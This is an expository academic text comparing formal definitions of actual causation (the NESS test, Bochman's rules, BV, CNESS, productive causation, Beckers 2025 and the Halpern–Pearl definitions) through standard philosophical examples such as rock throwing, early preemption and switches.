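"Necessary to the set" can mean two things. In Halpern's version of the test, the set is sufficient but stops being sufficient when the candidate is removed. One could instead require that the set stop being sufficient when the candidate takes some other value. These differ because removing "the first fire burned" from the set leaves open whether it burned, while changing its value means that it did not.

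Beckers proves that the two readings always agree for direct sufficiency, so for a single step it makes no difference whether one follows Wright in avoiding talk of alternatives. Suppose a list guarantees the outcome with C = c on it but not without it. Then the outcome fails under some combination of values for the unlisted variables, which now include C. In that combination C must have some value c′ other than c, because the outcome would follow if C had the value c. The list with C = c′ on it therefore does not guarantee the outcome. Conversely, if the list does not guarantee the outcome with C = c′ on it, it also does not guarantee it with C left off, since C might take the value c′.

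### From one step to several

As in the example of Suzy's throw, only variables in the outcome's own equation can be its direct causes. Wright's causal laws have the same limit, because each law links conditions to their immediate effect.

Beckers therefore defines a NESS cause as the start of a chain of direct NESS causes. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if there are facts C1 = c1, …, Cn = cn such that C = c is a direct NESS cause of C1 = c1, each fact in the sequence is a direct NESS cause of the next, and Cn = cn is a direct NESS cause of E = e. A direct NESS cause also counts, as a chain with no intermediate facts. Every fact in the chain must be true, and each link can have its own witness. So Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of the shattering, through the hit, and Billy's is not.

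Wright's first statement of the test does not mention chains, but Beckers finds them in a second version in the 2011 article. The idea is older. Wright and Puppe quote a 1931 formula by the German jurist Karl Engisch, under which an act causes an outcome only if laws of nature connect the act to the successive events that lead to the outcome. Engisch did not specify the logical form of each connection. Puppe did so in 1980, using the same weak necessity that Wright arrived at independently.

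Chains also make the but-for test a special case of the NESS test. Beckers relies on a theorem proved with Joost Vennekens in 2017. Under this theorem, E = e depends counterfactually on C = c exactly when C = c is a NESS cause of E = e and some other value of C would have been a NESS cause of a different value of E. So every but-for cause is a NESS cause, as Wright and Puppe say it should be.

### What chaining costs

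The equations D = C and E = D ∨ ¬C, in a context where C = 1, fit a well-known example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A boulder rolls towards a hiker (C), who ducks (D) and survives (E). The hiker ducks only if the boulder comes, and survives if the hiker ducks or there is no boulder.

The boulder is a direct NESS cause of the hiker's ducking, which is a direct NESS cause of the hiker's survival, since anyone who ducks survives whether or not there is a boulder. The boulder is therefore a NESS cause of the survival. But if the boulder had stayed where it was, the hiker would also have survived, and its staying put would have been a NESS cause of the survival.

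This trouble also arises without the NESS test. The ducking is a but-for cause of the survival, and the boulder is a but-for cause of the ducking. Anyone who thinks that every but-for cause is a cause, and that causation is transitive (a cause of a cause is a cause), has to say that the boulder caused the survival.

The rock model gives a similar result if Suzy does not throw. Billy's rock then breaks the bottle, and the chain runs as follows:

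- ST = 0 is directly sufficient for SH = 0: no throw, so no hit.
- SH = 0, with BT = 1 as witness, is directly sufficient for BH = 1. BT = 1 alone is not.
- BH = 1 is directly sufficient for BS = 1.

Suzy's not throwing is therefore a NESS cause of the shattering, and so is her throwing when she does throw. Beckers calls the first result unacceptable.

One could defend this verdict by noting that lists of conditions for a house fire routinely include absences, such as no heavy rain and no fire brigade, and that Suzy's rock was likewise absent from the path of Billy's. But the cases differ, because heavy rain would have saved the house, while Suzy's rock would not have saved the bottle. A lawyer could also accept the verdict and deny that it matters for liability. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit on responsibility, separate from causation, which applies when the injury would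 almost certainly have occurred anyway through some condition for which nobody is responsible. This separation might work in court, but saying that Suzy broke the bottle by keeping her rock out of the way remains just as unnatural.

These results arise because the definition tests necessity one link at a time. Removal and contrast give the same result for each link, but they can give different results for the whole chain, as Beckers shows with a train example. An engineer flips a switch, so the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Let F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch. Let T be 0 if the train takes the left track, 1 if it takes the right, and 2 if it breaks down and takes neither. Then T = F, and the train arrives (A = 1) unless T = 2.

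F = 1 is strongly sufficient for the arrival, by way of T = 1. The flip looks necessary if we remove F = 1 from the list, because nothing then guarantees that the train takes either track, but it looks irrelevant if we change F to 0, because the train then arrives by the left track. Beckers, like Halpern and Pearl, considers the second verdict correct. Yet the flip is a NESS cause of the arrival under the chain definition, because it caused the train to be on the right-hand track, and being on that track caused the train to arrive. To avoid this result, the definition must also require that the cause make a difference along the causal route as a whole.

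### Bochman's version without transitivity

Another response is to give up transitivity. *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (Bochman, 2018) formalizes the NESS test with causal rules instead of equations. A rule has the form "if these facts hold, they cause that one" and is written with a double arrow. The equation for the bottle becomes three rules: SH ⇒ BS; BH ⇒ BS; and ¬BH, ¬SH ⇒ ¬BS.

To find the causes of an actual outcome, Bochman first discards every rule whose "if" part is false. When Suzy and Billy both throw, this leaves ST ⇒ SH, SH ⇒ BS and SH ⇒ ¬BH. A fact is an actual cause of the outcome if the remaining rules derive the outcome from that fact and some set L of other true facts, but not from L alone. The derivation may take several steps, so Suzy's throw is a cause without a separate definition of chains. Billy's throw is not a cause because it appears in none of the remaining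 rules.

Discarding the idle rules blocks the argument by cases (either Suzy's rock hits or Billy's does) that made Billy's throw weakly sufficient for the shattering. Bochman proves that keeping all the rules but forbidding arguments by cases gives the same verdicts.

Bochman also requires that no rule follow from the others, which solves the problem of the idle battery. In a story with the same equation, someone pushes Jones in front of a truck, which kills Jones, and a bus would have killed Jones without the push. Under Beckers's definition, the bus is a direct NESS cause of the collision, just as the idle battery is a direct NESS cause of the light. In Bochman's version, the rule "truck and bus ⇒ hit" follows by cases from the two rules about the push, so it cannot be on the list, and the bus no longer counts as a direct NESS cause. Mill's demand for the smallest set of laws has the same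 effect.

A drawback is that the verdicts depend on how one writes the rules. The rules ST ⇒ BS and BT ⇒ BS describe two rocks that each break the bottle, while ST ⇒ BS and ¬ST, BT ⇒ BS describe a case where Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. Both pairs correspond to the same equation, BS = ST ∨ BT. Bochman counts this as a benefit, since the rules can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's without variables for the hits, and suggests that sensitivity to wording may belong to causation itself. Beckers's complaint about Baldwin and Neufeld would also apply here. It has less force if the different rules really stand for different mechanisms, but then the modeler has to know in advance that Suzy's throw preempts Billy's.

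Bochman's counterexample to transitivity comes from Douglas Ehring. Jones puts potassium salts into a hot fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites some material nearby. The ordinary flame would have ignited it too. The rules that apply are:

- salts, fire ⇒ purple flame
- fire ⇒ ignition
- purple flame ⇒ ignition

The salts caused the purple flame, with the fire in L, and the purple flame caused the ignition. But the salts did not cause the ignition, because they need the fire to have any effect, and the fire is enough for the ignition without them. Under Beckers's definition they did cause it, because each link has its own witness and the definition doesn't check whether the fire, the witness for the first link, is already enough for the ignition. Bochman's definition puts everything the salts need into one set and tests that set.

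Beckers objects to Bochman's definition as a reading of Wright because Wright's causation is transitive and because some but-for causes fail Bochman's test. In Bochman's own example, A flips a switch, which forces B to flip another, and an electrode shocks C if both switches are in the same position. B's flip leads to the shock only together with A's, but A's flip is sufficient by itself because it also leads to B's. B's flip is therefore never necessary under Bochman's test, even though C would have escaped the shock if B had somehow not flipped the switch.

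Bochman presents this as a finer judgment than counterfactual theories can make. He treats B's flip and the shock as two effects of what A did. This is hard to accept, because the positions of both switches made the electrode fire, and B set one of them. B may well have an excuse, because A left B no choice, but Wright and Puppe insist on separating excuses from causation.

The table compares the verdicts. The last two rows follow from applying Bochman's definition to the boulder and to the rock model.

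| Candidate cause and outcome | But-for test | NESS cause (Beckers) | Bochman |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of seven units, injury | no | yes | yes |
| The bus, Jones's death | no | yes | no |
| The salts, ignition | no | yes | no |
| B's flip, shock | yes | yes | no |
| The boulder, survival | no | yes | yes |
| Suzy's not throwing, shattering | no | yes | yes |

The objection about but-for causes seems decisive against Bochman's definition as an account of what Wright meant. The objection about transitivity is weaker. In his one-sentence statement of the test, which Bochman quotes, Wright refers to one set of existing conditions and does not mention chains. Beckers also remarks elsewhere that the failure of transitivity "has become broadly accepted", though that claim is about causation, not Wright.

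A definition can also be non-transitive and still count every but-for cause as a cause. The combination of strong sufficiency and removal, which made the engineer's flip a cause of the arrival, is one such definition. Beckers illustrates its non-transitivity with Z = Y ∨ W, where Y = X ∧ W. This example has the same structure as the purple flame, with X as the salts, W as the fire, Y as the purple flame and Z as the ignition.

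The same example shows that Halpern's 2008 definition is not transitive. Beckers could not tell whether it was, and Halpern told Beckers that it was not meant to be. Under that definition, the salts are a cause of the purple flame, and the purple flame is a cause of the ignition. But the salts are not a cause of the ignition, because they are sufficient only with the fire or the purple flame on the list, and each of those is sufficient without the salts.

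A theory can reject transitivity as a general rule and still accept the causal chains that nobody disputes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), for instance, treats an event that makes a fact true as a direct NESS cause of that fact at every later time, until something makes the fact false. If someone opens a valve on Monday and nothing closes it, the opening is still a cause of the valve being open on Friday.

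But a non-transitive definition of this kind removes only some of the unwanted causes. It excludes the salts because they depend on a fire that was sufficient without them. It keeps the boulder, which leads to the ducking and so to the survival by itself, because nothing else in the set does. It also keeps Suzy's not throwing, which needs Billy's throw, because his throw leads to a hit only if her rock is out of the way. In both cases the opposite fact would have led to the same outcome by another route, which the test doesn't cover because it only removes facts from the actual route.

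## Adding a requirement that the cause makes a difference

A condition can be a NESS cause of an outcome even when its opposite would have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. The boulder helps the hiker survive by making the hiker duck, and the absence of a boulder would have done so more directly. In 2017, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens published a definition that excludes such conditions. They did not know at the time that it had any connection with Wright's test. Beckers worked out the connection later, prompted by a remark of Bochman's, and restated the definition in terms of NESS causes. C = c is a BV cause of E = e, in a model M with context u, if:

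- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e.
- For some other value c′ of C, C = c′ is not a NESS cause of E = e in the model with [C ← c′].

The but-for test has the same form but a stricter second condition. By the theorem mentioned earlier, it requires that some alternative value c′ would be a NESS cause of a different value of E. For a BV cause, the alternative only has to play no part in bringing about the outcome and need not prevent it.

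The first fire is a BV cause but not a but-for cause. Without it, the second fire would have destroyed the house alone, and the absence of the first fire would have contributed nothing to the loss. Every but-for cause is a BV cause, and every BV cause is a NESS cause.

The boulder is not a BV cause of the hiker's survival, because its absence would also have been a NESS cause. For the same reason, Suzy's not throwing is not a BV cause of the shattering.

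### The trainee and the supervisor

The BV definition gives a worse result for the trainee assassin. The equations were:

- Supervisor = ¬Trainee
- Victim = Trainee ∨ Supervisor

This time the trainee shoots and kills the victim, and the supervisor never fires. The trainee's shot is directly sufficient for the death, so it is a NESS cause. If Trainee were set to 0, holding fire would be directly sufficient for the supervisor's shot, which would be directly sufficient for the death. Holding fire would therefore also have been a NESS cause of the death, so the trainee's shot is not a BV cause.

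Beckers and Vennekens defended this verdict with an argument about probabilities, and in 2018 they published a second version of their definition that added conditions about timing. It is still hard to accept that a bullet that killed someone did not cause the death. The supervisor's inaction isn't a cause either, so under the BV definition the death has no cause in this model. Beckers made the same complaint about Halpern's early proposal.

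The BV definition gets the assassin story wrong for the same reason it gets the boulder story right. The two stories have the same equations if the trainee's holding fire corresponds to the boulder's arrival, the supervisor's shot to the ducking, and the death to the hiker's survival. The boulder story is then the assassin story in the context where the trainee loses nerve. The BV definition tests whether both values of a variable lead to the outcome, regardless of which value was actual. To count the trainee's shot as a cause but not the boulder, a definition has to treat the two values differently.

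Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, does this by comparing routes. The path of a NESS cause is the list of variables between it and the outcome in a chain of direct NESS causes. The path is empty if the cause is direct. A subpath contains only variables from the path. C = c is a CNESS cause of E = e if:

- C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path p.
- For some other value c′, C = c′ is not a NESS cause of E = e along any subpath of p in the model with [C ← c′].

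The trainee's shot has an empty path to the death. Holding fire would have led to the death only through Supervisor, which is not on that path, so the shot is a CNESS cause. If the trainee instead holds fire, the path is Supervisor. The alternative, shooting, has an empty path, which is a subpath of every path, so holding fire is not a CNESS cause, though the supervisor's shot is. Beckers explains a similar condition in another definition by saying that if an alternative achieves the same end by fewer means, the actual value was not necessary for that end.

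The rocks work the same way. Here are the paths in each case:

| Candidate cause | Its path | Path of the alternative | BV cause | CNESS cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee shoots | empty | Supervisor | no | yes |
| Trainee holds fire | Supervisor | empty | no | no |
| Suzy throws | SH | SH, BH | no | yes |
| Suzy does not throw | SH, BH | SH | no | no |
| Boulder comes | ducking | empty | no | no |
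| No boulder comes | empty | ducking | no | yes |

In the last row, no boulder comes, and its absence is a CNESS cause of the hiker's survival, even though the hiker would have ducked if one had come. This is odd, but it must follow if the trainee's shot in the first row is a cause, because the two examples have the same equations.

In the purple flame example, the salts are still both a BV cause and a CNESS cause of the ignition, although an ordinary flame would have ignited the material just as well. They meet both definitions because they are a NESS cause of the ignition through the flame's color, and leaving them out would not have contributed to the ignition.

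Wright would presumably object to both definitions, since they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Beckers presents CNESS as a compromise between counterfactual accounts and regularity accounts like Wright's, which define causes by laws and sufficient sets. The two approaches can be closer than their supporters think. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) examines a definition that the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther offer as a rival to counterfactual accounts. Beckers proves that this definition gives the same verdicts in every model as one of their own regularity definitions and as a version that explicitly supposes the cause absent.

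This shows that one can't tell from the phrasing of a definition's conditions whether it makes causes depend on counterfactuals. Wright's own test still isn't counterfactual. It counts the boulder as a cause only because it doesn't take into account what would have happened without the boulder.

### Switches

Comparing routes creates a new problem with switches, which change the route to an outcome that would have come about either way. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, use a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits to a light Y:

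- C1 = S
- C2 = ¬S
- Y = C1 ∨ C2

With S = 1, the first circuit is live and the light is on. If S had been 0, the second circuit would have been live and the light would still have been on. Most people say the switch did not cause the light to be on. But S = 1 is a NESS cause along C1, while S = 0 would have been one along C2, which is not on that path. The switch is therefore a CNESS cause, though it is not a cause under the BV definition.

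Lee and Bareinboim explain the mistake by saying that a switch "always belongs to some sufficient set, so the NESS test never rejects it". This is nearly right about the plain NESS test. In Beckers's railway example, the track T follows the switch F, and the train arrives unless it takes neither track (T = 2). The flip is a NESS cause of the arrival, and stops being one only if the model leaves out the value T = 2. The train then arrives under every setting, so the empty list is already sufficient and nothing is a cause of the arrival. Beckers thinks that version makes little sense as a model.

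However, the statement is too general to explain why CNESS fails. The flip leads to the arrival along T, and leaving the switch alone would lead to it along the same path, so the flip is not a CNESS cause. The selector on the lamp with two batteries is not a CNESS cause either, because each of its positions is a direct NESS cause of the light.

CNESS therefore goes wrong only when the two routes have separate variables. This is arguably worse than accepting every switch. Suppose a second engineer models the same railway with one variable for each track, R = F and L = ¬F, and lets the train arrive if it is on either. These equations are the same as those for the two circuits, so the flip becomes a CNESS cause of the arrival. The fact that two circuits can both be live, while a train can't be on two tracks, doesn't justify treating circuits differently, because it has no bearing on whether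 the switch caused the light to be on when only one circuit was live.

Whether flipping a switch counts as a cause can also depend on the options available. If the engineer could have derailed the train by setting the switch to a third position, the flip would be a but-for cause of the arrival, and so a cause under all of these definitions. That may be reasonable if derailing the train was a realistic option. Dyrkolbotn complains about a similar dependence in the poisoning case, where whether Jane's half dose counts as a cause can depend on what smaller doses Julie might have given.

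### Requiring every step to be a cause

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, productive actual causation, is meant to exclude switches and keep preempting causes. It combines dependence and production, two ideas that philosophers often separate. Dependence means that the outcome would change if the cause did, and production means that influence passes from the cause to the outcome through the steps between them.

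To test whether X = x caused Y = y, one chooses an alternative value x′ and a witness, which is a set of other variables to hold at chosen values. The witness may include only variables that would keep their actual values if X changed to x′. Their chosen values, however, need not be the actual ones. X = x is a cause if some choice meets three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Setting X to x′ and the witness to its chosen values changes the outcome, and no smaller part of that set of variables could change it.
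- **Production.** Some path runs from X to Y, outside the witness, on which every intermediate variable changes value and is itself a cause of Y = y.
- **Asymmetry.** In the model with [X ← x′], X = x′ does not itself meet the first two conditions for Y = y.

The second fire would burn whether or not the first did, so the witness for the first fire may include the second with the value 0. With both fires out, the house survives, though removing either fire alone would not save it. The first fire affects the house directly, so there are no intermediate steps to check. Asymmetry also holds. If the first fire had not burned, its absence would not meet the dependence condition, because lighting it could not save the house, whatever the second fire did. The first fire is therefore a cause. By the same reasoning, so is each of the seven units of pollution, with two other units set to 0 as the witness.

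If Suzy did not throw, SH and BH would both change, so only BT can go into the witness for her throw. If neither Suzy nor Billy throws, the bottle survives. SH changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause of the shattering, so production holds. If Suzy had not thrown, her throwing could not have saved the bottle, so asymmetry holds too.

Billy's throw does not meet the production requirement. With SH set to 0 as the witness, whether the bottle shatters depends on whether he throws. But the only path from his throw to the shattering runs through BH, which was actually 0 and would still be 0 if he had not thrown, so his throw had no influence along that path.

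The switch fails the dependence condition because both circuits change with it, so neither can go into the witness, and with no witness the light stays on when the switch is changed. The lamp's selector fails the asymmetry condition. With battery A flat, moving the selector from B to A would darken the lamp. But if the selector had been on A, then with battery B flat, moving it to B would also have darkened the lamp. Both positions pass the first two conditions, so neither is a cause.

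As written, the production condition requires each intermediate variable to be a cause with the same witness as the original candidate. In a firing squad where a captain's order makes two riflemen shoot, this would exclude the order as a cause, since neither rifleman's shot makes a difference while the other still shoots. But Lee and Bareinboim count the order as a cause, and they give the rifleman a different witness when they work through the example. They seem to intend a looser reading, in which the witnesses may differ.

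The requirement that no smaller intervention change the outcome rules out some candidate causes, which is not always welcome. Lee and Bareinboim approve of this in an example with a controller X1 that is on, a relay X2 = ¬X1 and a device Y = ¬X1 ∧ X2. They say that the relay's being off does not cause the device to be off, because the controller determines everything. But in a story by Rosenberg and Glymour that Beckers quotes, a gang leader orders the members to join in a murder, and all of them shoot the victim at once. With one follower, the equations are Follower = Leader and Victim = Leader ∨ Follower. These are the relay example's equations with 0 and 1 swapped for some variables, so if the relay's being off is not a cause, the follower's shot is not a cause of the victim's death either.

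Rosenberg and Glymour call such a result "morally intolerable". Morality aside, it's hard to see why the follower's shot would not be a cause of the death just because the follower was obeying an order. The shot is directly sufficient for the death, and it is a cause under both BV and CNESS.

### The assassin and the switch

In the assassin model, the supervisor's behavior changes with the trainee's, so Supervisor cannot be in the witness. With no witness, changing Trainee to 0 leaves the victim dead. Dependence therefore fails, so the trainee's shot is not a cause under the productive definition, and the death again has no cause in this model.

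Lee and Bareinboim accept this kind of result. Philosophers call the assassin's case early preemption, because the backup withdraws before it starts, while Billy's is late preemption. Lee and Bareinboim analyze a version in which Billy holds back if he sees Suzy throw, and conclude that it has the structure of a switch. They also describe a switch that controls a light directly and a relay that opposes the switch, with W = ¬X and Y = X ∨ W. These are the same equations as the assassin's, so any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must classify both cases the same way.

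They reply that it is the modeler's job to distinguish preemption from switching. The model must include intermediate variables that trace how the outcome came about, or an outcome variable that records the manner in which it did. This works for the rock-throwing example. In a model without variables for the hits, where Billy's rock has an effect only if Suzy doesn't throw, they treat her throw as a switch. Adding the hit variables SH and BH makes her throw a cause.

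But intermediate variables don't help with the trainee example. If we added one for whether each bullet hits the victim, both would change with the trainee's choice, so neither could go into the witness. The equations would be those of the two circuits with an extra step. Lee and Bareinboim offer two other repairs for early preemption.

One option is to record whose bullet killed the victim. If the outcome is "killed by the trainee", the trainee's shot is a cause, since otherwise the supervisor would have been the killer. Lawyers have long made the same repair by describing the injury in more detail, and Wright and Puppe's objection that the description already contains the answer applies here too. The but-for test would also be sufficient, making the new definition unnecessary. Lee and Bareinboim say that the question determines how much detail the outcome needs. The question here is why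 the victim died rather than lived, so the outcome should have two values.

The other repair uses the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else can break a chain of causation. The modeler marks Supervisor as a free choice, cuts the arrow into it and fixes it at 0. The victim then lives if the trainee doesn't shoot, so the trainee's shot is a cause. But this makes the verdict depend on whether the backup is a person. If the backup were a spring-loaded gun set to fire whenever the trainee didn't, the trainee's shot would not count as a cause, even though the same bullet hit the victim.

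A simpler change is to add a variable that the trainee does not affect. Let Ready be 1 if the supervisor is present and prepared to shoot, so that Supervisor = Ready ∧ ¬Trainee. Ready can go into the witness with the value 0, and the trainee's shot then meets all three conditions. Unfortunately, this result does not last. Add Loaded, for whether the trainee's gun is loaded, so that

Victim = (Trainee ∧ Loaded) ∨ Supervisor.

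Suppose the trainee had held fire and the supervisor had shot. If the trainee had instead pulled the trigger of an unloaded gun, the supervisor would have stood down and the victim would have lived. Holding fire therefore also meets the dependence and production conditions, so asymmetry fails and the trainee's shot is again not a cause.

| Variables in the assassin model | BV | CNESS | Productive |
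|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, Supervisor, Victim | no | yes | no |
| The same, with Ready | no | yes | yes |
| The same, with Ready and Loaded | no | yes | no |

The killing is the same in every row. The gun was loaded and the supervisor was ready all along. We can reasonably ask a modeler to include the facts that distinguish preemption from a switch, but Loaded and Ready are the same sort of fact, and there is no obvious reason to include only one of them.

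Some accounts separate the two cases by adding information to the equations. Andreas and Günther's later definitions label some values as defaults and others as deviations, so the test can set aside a backup that deviates from the default. Beckers points out that this gives the wrong verdict in early preemption cases where the backup is not a deviation. A supervisor who always steps in when a trainee fails might be one example. Andreas and Günther had earlier relied on structure alone. If that approach is right, their later definitions misjudge several variants of the switch.

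### Beckers's definition for nondeterministic models

The definitions so far have mostly been judged by how well they handle examples. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts instead from the purpose of causal statements and argues that they help people communicate and learn the structure of a causal model.

The models are more general than the ones above because an equation may allow several values for the same inputs. One can therefore ask what might have happened as well as what would have. Suppose experiments show that recovery is possible under each of two treatments but guaranteed under neither. These results are also compatible with a model in which the choice of treatment has no effect on recovery. One counterfactual fact is enough to rule that model out, namely that a particular patient who did not recover might have recovered with the other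 treatment.

The true model may allow more possibilities and have fewer arrows between its variables than the simplest model that fits all the experiments so far. Beckers therefore also considers simplified models, in which some arrows are missing and chance replaces the missing inputs. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if, in at least one permitted simplification, Y might have been different had X been different. Such a causal statement is the weakest claim about dependence that could show that the true model is not among those under consideration.

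Two restrictions limit the simplifications. Removing an arrow must leave no indirect route between the two variables it joined. The formal conditions also imply that the actual values of a variable's remaining inputs must still guarantee that variable's actual value. This second restriction is direct sufficiency again, so the definition retains part of the NESS test even though the test isn't part of its wording.

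In the rock-throwing model, the arrow from BH to BS can be removed because Suzy's hit alone guarantees the shattering. The new equation sets BS to 1 if her rock hits and allows either value if it does not. Without her throw, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. The arrow from SH to BS cannot be removed, because Billy's miss doesn't guarantee that the bottle breaks. No permitted simplification makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

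Beckers says that the verdicts are almost identical to those of a 2021 definition that combines strong sufficiency with the contrastive reading of necessity. In one case where they differ, Suzy does not throw, Billy breaks the bottle, and Suzy's rock hits only if she throws accurately (SH = ST ∧ SA). Not throwing guarantees that her rock misses, but throwing alone does not guarantee a hit. This contrast is enough to make her not throwing a cause of the shattering under the 2021 definition, but it is not a cause under the new one.

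CNESS also implies here, implausibly, that Suzy can cause the bottle to shatter by not throwing a rock that would have missed it. If her throw would have been accurate, her not throwing is not a CNESS cause, as before. If it would have missed, her not throwing is a CNESS cause, because throwing would have contributed nothing to the shattering.

The 2021 and 2025 definitions also seem to differ on the gang example, although Beckers reports that they agree on every example in the 2021 paper. Under the 2021 definition, the follower's shot is a cause. Under the 2025 definition, the shot would make a difference only if the arrow from Leader to Victim could be removed. It can't be, because an indirect route through Follower would remain. The arrow from Leader to Follower can't be removed either, because nothing else determines what the follower does.

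The table compares the four definitions. Where the text has not worked through a verdict, it follows from applying the definition to the equations.

| Candidate cause and outcome | BV | CNESS | Productive | Beckers 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two fires, loss of the house | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy's throw, shattering | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Trainee's shot, death (three variables) | no | yes | no | yes |
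| Switch with two circuits, light | no | yes | no | yes |
| Engineer's flip, arrival (one track variable) | no | no | no | no |
| Selector on B, light | no | no | no | yes |
| Charge in idle battery A, light | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Salts, ignition | yes | yes | no | no |
| Follower's shot, death | yes | yes | no | no |

The idle battery counts as a cause in every column, so even with the requirement that a cause make a difference, we still need the earlier remedy of adding variables for the two currents. With those variables, the idle battery does not count as a cause under any of the four definitions.

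The trainee's shot and the switch with two circuits get the same verdict in every column. Lee and Bareinboim count the 2025 definition's acceptance of the switch as a defect inherited from CNESS. It is less clear that this is a defect by Beckers's own standard. Someone who learns that the light might have depended on the switch learns that the two are connected, which is useful for working out the wiring. But someone deciding who should be held responsible for an outcome already knows the wiring, and usually wants to know whether the person at the switch brought the outcome about or only changed how it came about.

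## Comparison with the Halpern–Pearl definitions

The best-known definitions of causation in structural causal models start from the but-for test, not from sufficient sets. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl observed that the test fails when a backup would have produced the outcome without the cause. They therefore let the tester hold other variables fixed before checking whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. The original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015) versions differ in the values at which the tester may hold those variables.

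Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out the form that all three share. A cause X = x may be one fact or several facts together, and it must meet three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome φ both actually happened.
- AC2: with certain other variables held fixed, φ depends on X = x.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from being a cause of a fire. Only AC2 changes between versions.

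### What the tester may hold fixed

For the original definition, the tester splits the variables into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, the route from X to the outcome, and W contains everything else. The tester then picks any values w for W, whether or not they are the actual ones, and some alternative value x′. AC2 has two parts:

- (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.

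Part (a) is the but-for test under the chosen values. Part (b) requires the outcome to occur under those values when X keeps its actual value, even if the tester resets some variables on the route from X to the outcome to their actual values. The first fire passes both parts if W contains the second fire, set to 0. Billy's throw meets part (a) if Suzy's throw is set to 0, but it fails part (b) because his rock actually missed, and resetting BH to 0 leaves the bottle whole.

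Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, an online reissue of the 2001 paper, considered allowing only actual values, which would make part (b) hold automatically. They rejected this because of cases like two arsonists whose matches are each enough to burn down a forest. As long as the second match keeps its actual value, the fire doesn't depend on the first.

This freedom let in a bad case, found by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies (E) if someone loads a gun (C) and a first gunman fires it (D), or if a second gunman fires a different gun (A):

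E = (C ∧ D) ∨ A

Suppose someone loads the first gun, the first gunman doesn't fire, and the second gunman kills the prisoner. If we set D to 1 (the first gunman fires) and A to 0 (the second doesn't), the death depends on the loading. The loading is therefore a cause of the death under the original definition, even though nobody fired that gun. The updated definition prevents this by requiring part (b) to hold also when we set only some of the variables in W. If we set A to 0 and leave D at its actual value of 0, the prisoner survives even though the first gun is loaded, so the loading is no longer a cause.

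Causes under the original definition are always single facts. Halpern found in 2008 that, as a side effect of the change, a cause under the updated definition can be a conjunction of facts. In one example, A and B vote for a candidate, and two scanners record B's vote. A has access to the scanners and would set both to 0 if A did not vote for the candidate. The candidate wins if A votes for her or both scanners read 1. Under the updated definition, the two readings together are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause alone. Under the NESS test, each reading is a cause, because the two are sufficient together but not alone.

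The modified definition returns to the idea Halpern and Pearl had set aside. It keeps only part (a) and requires w to consist of the actual values. Suzy's throw satisfies this condition because BH was actually 0, and if BH is held at 0 and she doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't shatter.

In words, the tester may hold the other variables:

- at any values, if the outcome still occurs with all of them set (original);
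- at any values, if the outcome still occurs with any selection of them set (updated);
- only at the values they actually had (modified).

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, and that each part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The modified definition is therefore the strictest if the parts of a cause count as causes.

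### Beckers's twelve definitions

Beckers compares these definitions with the NESS test by building a family of definitions whose witnesses contain only true facts. They combine the six notions of sufficiency with the two readings of necessity, contrast (the candidate takes some other value) and removal (it leaves the set). That makes twelve definitions, which Beckers numbers as follows:

| Sufficiency | Contrast | Removal |
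|---|---|---|
| Weak, actual context | 1, the modified HP definition | 7, impossible to satisfy |
| Strong, actual context | 2, Beckers's choice | 8 |
| Direct, actual context | 3 | 9, same as 3 |
| Weak, all contexts | 4 | 10 |
| Strong, all contexts | 5, same as 2 | 11, same as 8 |
| Direct, all contexts | 6, same as 3 | 12, same as 3 |

The modified HP definition is equivalent to number 1 of the twelve, while the original and updated definitions match none of them. In those two definitions, the witness may contain false statements, such as "the second fire did not burn", so the witness and the candidate need not form a set of actual conditions.

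Beckers concludes that, of the three definitions, only the modified one formalizes the intuition behind the NESS test. The proof makes this look less impressive. Every list of true facts is weakly sufficient in the actual context, so the sufficiency requirement excludes nothing, and only the but-for test with some facts held fixed remains. Number 1 has the form of a NESS test, but it doesn't distinguish conditions that are sufficient for an outcome from conditions that aren't.

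Beckers rejects four of the other five distinct definitions. Number 3 is limited to direct causes, number 4 makes Billy's throw a cause, and number 8 makes the engineer's flip a cause of the train's arrival. Number 10 misses some but-for causes. For example, when Y = X ∧ A, X = A and A = 1, X is a but-for cause of Y because Y would be 0 if X were 0. But A = 1 is weakly sufficient for Y by itself, because it also brings about X = 1, so X is never necessary under number 10.

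That leaves number 2, which the table at the end calls "Beckers 2021". X = x is a cause of Y = y if there are true facts W = w and a network N of variables leading to Y such that:

- X = x and W = w are strongly sufficient for Y = y along N;
- for some x′, X = x′ and the same W = w are not strongly sufficient for Y = y along N or any part of it.

AC1 and AC3 also apply. CNESS also compares routes, but it allows a different witness for each link in a chain, whereas the 2021 definition uses one witness for the whole route. In the purple flame example, the salts are a CNESS cause of the ignition but not a cause under the 2021 definition, because the witness must include the fire, which is enough for ignition without the salts.

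### Two fires and seven polluters

Each fire is a NESS cause of the loss of the house. Neither fire alone is a cause under the modified definition, which allows the other fire to be held only at its actual value of 1. The two fires together are a cause, because the house survives if both variables are 0, and each fire is part of that cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition, and he later suggested treating the two as the same.

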